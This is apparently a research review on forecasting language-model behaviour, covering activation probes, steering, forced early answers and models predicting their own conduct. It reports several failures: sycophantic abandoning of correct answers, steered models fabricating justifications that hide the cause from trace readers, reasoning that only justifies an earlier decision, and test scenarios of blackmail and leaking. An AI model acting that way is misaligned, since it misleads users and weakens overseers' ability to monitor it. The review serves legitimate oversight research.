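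Researchers run the model on many questions, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and let the model reason and answer. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's answers from the activations, and test it on new questions. The probe is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A more powerful classifier might compute the answers itself, so its success would reveal little about the model.

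### Subtracting the averages

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used one of the simplest probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's activation at the final colon. The model then wrote its reasoning and chose option A or B. The order of the options was random, so a preference for one letter could not help the probe.

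At each layer, they averaged the activations for the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction $w$. They scored each new activation $x$ by its cosine similarity to that direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

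Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new activation of (4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with this direction, and one of (1, 3) has −0.14, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to end in "yes". The probe learns to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one, because its training labels are the model's own answers, right or wrong.

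With 500 training and 500 test questions per task, the best layer's AUC (another name for AUROC) was:

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Judging social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
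| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

On anachronisms and social judgements, the probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written anything. Choosing the layer by its score on the test questions inflates the probes' scores slightly, but this hardly matters when the score is 0.99.

Answers to logic questions were harder to predict. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models compute those answers while reasoning, since reasoning improved accuracy most on that task. This explanation fits the differences between tasks but not those between models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65% to 90%, yet its answers were more predictable than those of the other four models. Reasoning did not improve Gemma 2 2B's accuracy, yet its answers were the least predictable. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's reasoning with an ellipsis on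 50 logic questions it had answered correctly, only one answer changed.

A probe's low accuracy is poor evidence that the reasoning produced the answer. The model may be able to work out the answer in one step but do so only when it reaches the point where it must give the answer, or the activation may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't use.

### Decisions to call a tool

Those five models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two models that had such training, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models received a user's request and a list of tools, such as a function that looks up the weather, and after reasoning either called a tool or did not. The researchers used the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks to train linear probes to predict whether a model would call a tool.

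Just before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Its predictions became less accurate early in the trace and recovered by the end. The probe's predictions before and after reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, though reasoning may still have changed a sizeable minority of the decisions.

### Probes that can decline to predict

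A probe that is right 80% of the time is risky to act on unless you know which of its predictions to trust. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate.

In its standard form, the method gives each of $n$ held-out examples a score that is high when the classifier gave the true label $y_i$ a low probability:

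$$s_i = 1 - p_i(y_i)$$

To limit errors to a rate $\epsilon$, the user takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$-th smallest score as a cut-off. With 99 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest. If the cut-off is 0.4, the user lists, for each new example, every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.6. The list will include the true label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones. With this cut-off, the list never has more than one label and is sometimes empty, which counts as an error.

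Ashok and May use a variation on this. They find the lowest probability threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's held-out predictions were right. The probe's prediction is used only when its probability is above that threshold, and otherwise the model reasons as usual. The standard guarantee doesn't fully carry over, because it applies across all examples, whereas the 90% target applies only to those where the probe's prediction is used. A threshold that only just reaches 90% on held-out data can also fall short on new data. In one of their tests, predicting whether a model would follow a required data format, accuracy fell as low as 84%. The error bound is therefore better treated as a target that the probes usually meet.

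Llama 3.1 8B had to write an explanation before choosing a label on 27 classification datasets. Probes predicted its choice from its internal activity, and using their predictions in place of the explanation when they were confident cut computation by 65% on average. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The probes tended to mispredict the model on questions that the model got wrong, so many of their errors did not lower accuracy.

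The probes also predicted whether the model would refuse a request, making confident predictions for 83% of a mix of harmful and harmless requests. In another test, on answerable and unanswerable questions, they made confident predictions for only 15%. In both tests, more than 90% of the confident predictions were right.

The explanations were often short. In the paper's main example, Llama writes two sentences about bone cells before picking an option. Longer outputs were slightly harder to predict, so the results may not extend to traces of several thousand tokens.

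### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Ashok and May also tried to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, but their probes did little better than chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Other researchers have had more success with open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is rare. In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), the same subtraction of averages separates questions a model will answer correctly from those it won't.

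They trained each probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects, using six open models at temperature 0. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with an outside classifier. The outside classifier saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model, and learned from the same record of right and wrong answers. Averaged over the six models, the AUROC figures are:

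| Test questions | Outside classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the outside classifier did slightly better than the probe without seeing the model's activations. A probe score of 0.78 could therefore reflect only how hard the questions look. The probe did better when the subject changed from trivia to cities. The outside classifier had probably learned which trivia topics the model was weak on, which doesn't help with cities, while the probe had learned something that applied more widely.

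The scores may reflect how familiar the model is with the subject of a question. For one model, the highest-scoring questions about birth years included those about Darwin and Einstein, which it answered correctly, and one about A. A. Milne, whose birth it placed ten years too late. The model had probably seen all three names often in training, which usually, but not always, means it has also learned the date.

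No method did well on the school mathematics problems, which take several steps. The paper interprets this as a sign that models represent factual and mathematical correctness separately, but the same trivia probe did very well on simple arithmetic. The difficulty seems to come from the multiple steps, and partly from transfer, since probes trained directly on the school problems did reasonably well. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, which suggests they were answering with little written working.

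Long reasoning seems to make correctness harder to predict with a linear probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the answer to predict whether the majority of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B would be right. At high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76, so the activations still held some information that the linear probe could not extract. When predicting the exact success rate, however, the network lost more accuracy at high effort than the linear probe did.

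### When activations beat the model's own words

In nearly every row of the table above, the probe predicts success much better than the model's stated confidence does. One possible interpretation is that the model knows how likely it is to be right but fails to say so. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* comes close to this view in its conclusion, which calls overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

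The paper's main comparison doesn't support such a strong reading. It tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, using a probe that read the model's activations late in its reasoning. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. But the two were equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the model. The probe had learned from tens of thousands of graded forecasts how often the model was right at a given level of confidence. A table that converts a stated 93% into 70% would provide much of the same improvement in calibration.

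A mathematics experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers used past results to correct the confidence stated by a version of Qwen3-8B trained to report it. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125 on unfamiliar problems, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

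Differences in ranking are stronger evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's words, because rescaling can't turn a poor ranking into a good one. On forecasts by the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. The advantage remained when the researchers removed runs in which the trace had already stated a probability. The probe had a similar advantage for the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, but it was no longer statistically clear after they removed runs with a drafted answer in the trace.

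Most of these probes use the reasoning as well as the question, so they don't measure pre-confidence. But in the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. In Dong and colleagues' work on reply length, early probes also beat the models' own estimates.

Even a better ranking doesn't show that the model has a belief about whether it will answer correctly. A probe trained on whether past answers were correct can combine traces of topic, familiarity and question style that the model itself never combines into an estimate. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, however, the questions that models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest probe scores, lower even than those they attempted and got wrong. The scores therefore correlate with whether a model attempts an answer, but this doesn't show that the signal affects whether it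 does.

This distinction matters less to an overseer than the probe's accuracy. Anyone who can read a model's activations and has a few thousand graded examples should probably trust a probe over the model's stated confidence, at least on questions like the ones the probe was trained on. Users of a closed model can't read its activations, so they have to correct its stated confidence instead.

### Whether the decision was already made

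Probes may score highly on coming answers because the model has already decided before the reasoning starts, in which case the reasoning may only justify that decision. But a probe could also score well by detecting how strongly the question suggests an answer. For example, one anachronism question has a soldier at Iwo Jima shouting into an iPhone. A classifier that had learned only that "iPhone" tends to appear in anachronistic sentences would get it right, and so would a probe that found a trace of the word in the activations.

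The tool-calling benchmarks have the same weakness. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, which by itself makes a tool call unlikely. The BFCL test combines one collection of requests in which the right tool is always available with another in which it never is, so a probe could succeed by recognising which collection a request came from. A text-only baseline, like the input-only classifiers that Singh and colleagues used, would show how much of a probe's score such clues explain. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report one.

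Mendi and Bent (2026) ran this check in *Why2Speak*. In their study, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent, for instance when the group has accepted a wrong fact. They compared the model with reasoning on to a version they fine-tuned to decide at once, with reasoning off. The text-only baseline was a classifier based on word counts that gave rarer words more weight.

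| What the classifier sees | AUROC, reasoning on | AUROC, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 | 0.621 |
| Activation at the end of the prompt | 0.664 | 0.997 |
| Activation after the reasoning | 0.976 | – |

With reasoning on, the activation before the reasoning trace predicted the decision hardly better than the words of the prompt did, and the difference is within the margin of error. Without that baseline, the activation's score of 0.664 might have been mistaken for evidence of a weak early decision. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model decided during the reasoning, and that the fine-tuned version had already decided by the end of the prompt.

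The 0.997 result is useful mainly because it shows that the probes can find a decision when there is one. The high score is not very surprising, since the next token in that version is the decision. Comparing it with the result for reasoning on doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because fine-tuning had also changed the model. With reasoning off, the original model chose to speak on almost every example, whether or not it should have. The probe that scored 0.976 may simply be picking up a conclusion the model has already written, as it often has by the end of a trace.

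The weak score before reasoning could also reflect a low noise ceiling, if the same prompt often led to speech in some runs and silence in others. One training experiment in the paper suggests that the ceiling was fairly high. The model made eight attempts at each prompt, and in about 15 of every 16 groups all eight earned the same reward, which implies the same decision. With more random sampling and larger groups, however, most groups were split. Repeated runs on the probed prompts would show how much an early probe could have achieved.

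If decisions usually were stable, then the prompt largely determined them, even though the early probe couldn't predict them. The model would have reached them through its reasoning, but with a predictable result. This also limits what a text-only baseline can establish, because a model computes its activations from the prompt, so a good enough text classifier could in principle predict anything a probe can. If a probe beats a word counter, the activation contains more than word choice, but the extra information may be an understanding of the situation and not yet a decision. In Mendi and Bent's data, a probe on the activation before reasoning could often tell what kind of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. It picked the right one of five types about half the time, against 20% by chance.

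Their main result also comes from short, three-line conversations. On full-length ones, they found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, but it was much weaker than the signal after reasoning. Cox and colleagues found a similar contrast when they repeated their tests on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, where probes were considerably weaker than on the other models for every task except anachronisms.

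Some reasoning models settle on an answer before they reason, and others do so later. An answer that takes a single judgement, such as spotting an iPhone in 1945, can often be read from the model's internal activity from the start, but it can still change during reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced models' reasoning about anachronisms with a version that subtly implied the wrong answer, the models switched answers in 52% to 78% of cases, even though the early probes on that task were almost perfect.

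### What steering adds

A probe can show that a direction in the activations goes with a certain answer, but not that it affects the answer. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" or a tool call, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away. If the direction were only a by-product, pushing along it should change answers no more often than pushing equally far along any other direction.

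Cox and colleagues made that comparison, using random directions perpendicular to $w$. Steering along $w$ flipped more answers than steering along the random directions in every model and task. At high strength, the random directions also flipped close to half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random steering affected less.

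Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about tools, with 100 test cases for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. Their summary gives flip rates between 7% and 79%. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
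| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. These results are good evidence that the original direction is related to calling tools. But in four of the eight tests, most decisions stayed the same even under the strongest push.

In the steered traces, the models often argued for the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it decided, after reasoning, to set the volume to 100. When steering made one of Cox and colleagues' models accept an implausible sentence about sport, the model claimed in its reasoning that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. A reader who saw only the trace would see no sign that steering had caused the answer.

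Cox and colleagues argue that such inventions show a model reasoning competently towards a fixed conclusion, not one whose reasoning has collapsed. Their classification of the flipped answers only partly supports this. A judge model checked a random sample of 200 for whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. It found 47 coherent arguments from false premises and 40 cases of true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 108, more than half the sample, had both faults, which damage to the model would also produce.

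The two experiments have a more basic weakness as evidence that the model decides before it reasons. Both teams calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it at every token the model then wrote, including the answer. This could have affected an early decision, each step of the reasoning, or the final choice directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether they changed an early decision.

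The tool-calling results suggest that much of the steering's effect came during the reasoning. The strongest steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on, but only 18% to 29% with reasoning off. If steering worked mainly by changing a decision made at the prompt, reasoning shouldn't make the model easier to steer. A reasoning trace adds several hundred tokens at which steering can affect the decision.

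In GPT-OSS-20B, a direction in the model's internal activity predicted its answers about anachronisms in advance with an AUC above 0.9, but steering along that direction had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues speculate that a model trained to reason relies more on what it has written. The model might also produce its answers using a different direction from the one that best predicts them.

A more precise test would steer the model only at the last prompt token and then let it reason without further intervention. If the answer still changed, the activation at that token would have influenced what followed. But strong steering can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, so a second test is needed. Researchers could remove the activation's component along the steering direction at the end of the prompt and check whether the model still reaches the same answers.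 If it did, the probe would have been reading information that predicts the answer but isn't needed to produce it.

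## How much reasoning changes the answer

How often reasoning changes a model's answer limits how accurately that answer can be predicted beforehand. When the model would give the same answer without reasoning, a forecaster can repeat that direct answer. But when the model reaches its answer by reasoning, the information needed to predict it may not exist yet.

### Forced early answering

Researchers find out when an answer settles by cutting a finished trace at several points and making the model answer immediately from each one. Yoon and colleagues did this to track confidence. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the trace after every sentence. They give the model the question and the first $i$ sentences of its trace, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and record how the model completes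 it. A trace of $n$ sentences yields the answers $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the direct answer and $A_n$ is the answer after the whole trace. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Lanham and colleagues used the technique in 2023 and found that cutting a trace short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models.

Suppose a model answers two multiple-choice questions. The easy one asks which planet is closest to the sun, and the hard one is a chemistry problem with several steps. The forced answers might look like this:

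| Share of the trace seen | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Hard question | C | A | C | D | D | D |
| Agreement with the final answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers usually plot the bottom row. Here it jumps from 50% to 100%, but with hundreds of questions whose answers settle at different points, the curve would rise smoothly even if every answer changed abruptly. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that a model approaches its answer gradually.

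Agreement at one cut also doesn't mean that the answer has settled. With four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time, and the model may still change its answer and later return to it. For this reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the right answer at some point in the trace from whether the answer stays right at every later point. Checking the second requires the rest of the trace.

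### Recall questions and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from a partial trace: the answer the model gave when forced to answer at that point, a probe on its activations, and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the text so far. The probe combined activations from all the tokens up to the cut. It predicted R1's answers with 88% accuracy, while an ordinary linear probe on a single token reached 32%, little better than chance.

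On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the trace reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions need several steps, all three began near chance and improved together. For R1, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's curve and the reader's was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two question sets differed much less in that model.

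Two of R1's traces show how much the individual cases behind these averages can differ. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had put more than 90% on the final answer before the trace began. Asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, R1 first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers, so a forecast based on the early activations would have been confident but wrong.

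Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace "performative". Part of the gap that led them to this label comes from their set-up. They told the trace reader not to solve the question itself and to make no prediction until the text favoured an option, so it was bound to lag on easy questions. This doesn't affect the finding that matters for forecasting, which is that the forced answers and the probe were right early on one set of questions and not on the other.

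Backtracking and sudden realisations in a reasoning trace are a poor guide to whether the answer is still undecided. They occurred 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 0.045 in the others. According to the paper's abstract, however, they appear "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's confidence shifts a lot.

Whether a question requires only recall also depends on the model, since a small model may have to work out a fact that a large one retrieves. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

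A developer can stop the trace when the probe is confident enough and use the probe's answer. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, it saves 68% and 50%, respectively, while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. R1 therefore still needed roughly half of its reasoning or more on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, which is far too late for the probe's answer to count as a prediction made in advance.

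### Answers that arrive partway through

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at traces where reasoning clearly helped, excluding every question the model could already answer correctly without it. The models still tended to reach their answer well before the end of the trace, often in a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest one-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

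Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the jump depends mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress question difficulty. The findings are compatible, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer at once. This removed most of the easy questions, so difficulty varied less and could have less effect on the position.

Before the jump, a model often gave a different answer, to which it assigned an average probability of 0.69. Separate runs on the same mathematics problem shared most of these provisional answers, so a forecaster who asked early could get the same wrong forecast several times and take the repetition as confirmation.

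The text after the jump had much less influence. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in that part of GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the part up to the jump. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because altering the later part left the earlier part intact. Altering half the numbers in the later part still changed 28% of answers, so that text has some effect.

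Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, by forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens on 3,551 problems. In half of the traces, the answer settled within the first 36% of the trace. On the hard problems, 54% of all reasoning tokens came after the answer had settled, compared with 64% on a broader set.

But Lorup could identify those points only in hindsight. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and by 2.4 on the broader set. Three such answers span more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, so the model quite often revised an answer that had looked stable for that long.

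Results differ for small models with short traces. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied why training can make reasoning traces hard for people to read, and first checked whether their models used the traces at all. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school word problems and measured the probability of the final answer $y$ given the question $x$ and the first part of the trace, $z_p$. If the answer were settled early and the rest of the trace had no effect on it, $\pi(y \mid x, z_p)$ would be close to its final value from the start. In nearly all runs, the probability kept rising towards the end of the trace, with the exception of one group of Gemma models.

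They also replaced each trace with one of similar length from another question. This lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.84 to 0.92 in the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, so the content of the trace mattered, not just the extra computation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a compatible result for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same kind of problem. The answer was rarely available early (under 5%) and became available gradually over the steps.

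These results conflict less with the others than they appear to. Sullivan and Koller limited their models to 256 tokens, and the example traces stop as soon as the sum is done, without a long stretch of rechecking. The last line of such a trace often contains the answer, which would raise the probability at the end anyway. All of these experiments suggest that, on problems that need calculation, the model usually doesn't have the answer at the start. They differ in how much the model writes after finding it.

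### Early signs of success, and a misleading token limit

A model's activations can indicate whether its answer will be right before it gives the answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models as they worked through 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, the probes predicted whether the answer would be right, with an average AUROC of 0.84.

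Much of that score comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The scores within each group are better evidence, and they were still well above chance, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones.

Difficulty also explains why the probe seemed to get worse later in the trace. Easy problems finish early, so the traces still running after a few hundred tokens are mostly from hard problems, whose answers are harder to predict at any point. Within each difficulty group, the probe's accuracy stayed roughly level.

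David did not report how well a probe does before the first token, so the four tokens may add nothing to what a probe could predict from the question alone. A bigger worry is that every trace had a 512-token limit, and 566 of the 1,500 reached it without finishing. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting whether the model would finish within the limit.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, nearly drew the wrong conclusion because of such a limit. Jo asked Qwen3-8B only one question, whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In the first full run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in 45–95% of trials with reasoning, depending on the system prompt, and in 85–100% without reasoning, so reasoning seemed to help.

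Jo read the 35 reasoning runs that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had run out of tokens mid-trace. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no trace ran out, and the model recommended walking in 85–100% of runs with reasoning too. Across all 210 runs, it chose walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Nine of the ten driving answers came with reasoning, so reasoning did correct a few answers.

The title's claim, that the model commits before it reasons, rests on weaker evidence. Jo used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to look for the coming answer. Just before the recommendation, its output was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. At the start of the reply, however, its output was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was phrased,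 with one phrasing getting 2 of 16 test cases right and another getting 11. The behavioural evidence is more convincing, although it comes from one small model and one question. That model gave the same wrong answer with and without reasoning, so its direct answer would have predicted its final answer very well.

### What the first words change

The software draws each token at random, so part of what shapes a trace is still undecided when the model makes its forecast. Liu, Yan and colleagues (*Beyond the Opening*, 2026) measured how much depends on the first token alone. They used three small models distilled from R1, whose traces on school mathematics problems were much longer when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". The researchers took traces with openings typical of the longer ones, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let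 the model continue.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the opening of the reasoning to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. A length forecast made before the first token can at best average over the possible openings, but the answer seems to depend much less on the opening.

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the answers were the same, though. With scores of 88.6% and 86.3%, at least about 75% of the questions must have been answered correctly both times. In the Llama model, replacing a short-type opening with "Okay" changed accuracy from 54.5% to 56.3%, which guarantees an overlap in correct answers of only about 11%. The evidence for stable answers is therefore good where the model usually succeeds, but thin on the questions it often gets wrong, where a forecast would be most useful.

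An early choice can also decide the outcome even when the model assigns it high confidence. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find a route through a branching graph, using examples that showed only the successful route. At the first branch, the trained models were highly confident in both right and wrong choices, so their confidence there would have been almost useless for predicting whether they would reach the target.

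### Which answers can be forecast

Datta and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between kinds of task. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort, and counted how often the forced answer stayed the same from the direct answer to the end of the trace:

| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
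| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 8–31% |

These figures slightly understate how well the direct answer predicts the final one, because they count an answer as changed even when the model switched away from it and then returned. The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, is an average over the four tasks and would be much higher on mathematics alone.

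When a model has to pick a tool, its direct answer is such a good forecast of its answer after reasoning that a self-prediction can add very little. The direct answer is also a good forecast for facts that a large model can recall. The tool-choice result probably doesn't extend to every decision about acting. The models in that test had to choose exactly one tool, whereas Mendi and Bent's model had to decide whether to speak at all, and it seems to have made that decision during its reasoning.

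For calculations and multi-step science problems, a model's direct answer is a much less reliable guide to its answer after reasoning. A forecaster would do better predicting whether the model will succeed than which answer it will give.

Some answers change during reasoning but are still easy to predict. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests how models read words such as "some", which in everyday use suggests "not all" but in logic allows "all". One model gave the everyday reading in 35.9% of answers without reasoning, 57.1% after 32 tokens of reasoning, and none at the end. These figures exclude cut-off traces that gave no valid answer. Using the model's answer without reasoning to predict its final answer would have been wrong more than a third of the time, while someone who knew from its earlier final answers that it always ended on the literal reading would have been right every time.

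## Asking a model how it would behave

People who deploy a model usually want to know how it tends to behave across many situations. They can measure this or ask the model. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a large comparison of the two approaches, with nine behavioural tests, twelve model entries from six labs and fifteen prediction methods.

Six of the twelve entries are small or mid-size models. The other six come from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered once with reasoning off and once with low-effort reasoning. Four of the smaller models also ran with low-effort reasoning, so seven entries could reason briefly before predicting, which a strict test of self-prediction would not allow.

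### One test in detail

The test of sycophancy, or giving in to users, uses MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions per subject. After each answer, a simulated user insists that a different option is right and asks the model to reconsider. Each subject is one condition, and its measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. If a model got 16 chemistry questions right and then abandoned 4 of those answers, its rate for chemistry would be 25%.

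The simplest way to get a predicted rate is to describe the situation to the model and ask in how many out of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The researchers did this for every subject and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They used 34 subjects to choose the best settings for each method, then scored the methods once on the other 23.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its correlation was scored as zero. The researchers then showed Llama the actual exam questions with the user's objections, asked for a prediction on each, and averaged these by subject. This raised the correlation to +0.20. Using the other models' average rate as the prediction, without asking Llama anything, gave a correlation of +0.37.

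### What more information adds

Averaged over all tests and models, predictions from a description alone correlated with behaviour at +0.04. The correlation was +0.19 when the models also saw their own measured rates in other conditions, and +0.24 with the exact test items. Even that last correlation is typically only about a quarter of the noise ceiling.

The improvement came from the items. When the researchers explained how a test worked but showed no items, predictions were no better than with the bare description.

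Changing the form of the question helped almost as much as the items did. When asked which of two described situations would more likely lead them to act in a certain way, models reached +0.22 on average. This form lets a model rank situations without stating an incriminating number, and comparing two cases may also be easier than estimating a rate.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried measuring the model's behavior instead of asking about it. Another model wrote new scenarios from the description, and the researchers recorded what the model under test did in them. This used far more resources and reached a correlation of only +0.14. It worked well on one test, Anthropic's scenarios of blackmail, leaking and letting someone die, with a correlation of +0.56. That fell to +0.27 when the model writing the scenarios could see the original prompts, because it copied their format, an inbox full of emails,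 but mostly left out the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

### Taking the model out of the question

The +0.24 may not reflect self-knowledge, so the main control is the generic-subject question, which gives the same information but asks about capable AI agents in general. Another control predicts the target model's behavior from the average of the other models' answers about themselves.

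| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

With the exact items, the generic question did as well as the personal one. The difference was 0.03 in favour of the generic question, with a 95% interval from 0.10 in its favour to 0.03 against it. Asking a model about itself therefore has at most a very small advantage here.

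The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. The average could therefore beat a model's own answer even if that model knew a little about itself. In a fairer comparison, which uses one model's answers at a time, a model's item-informed answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

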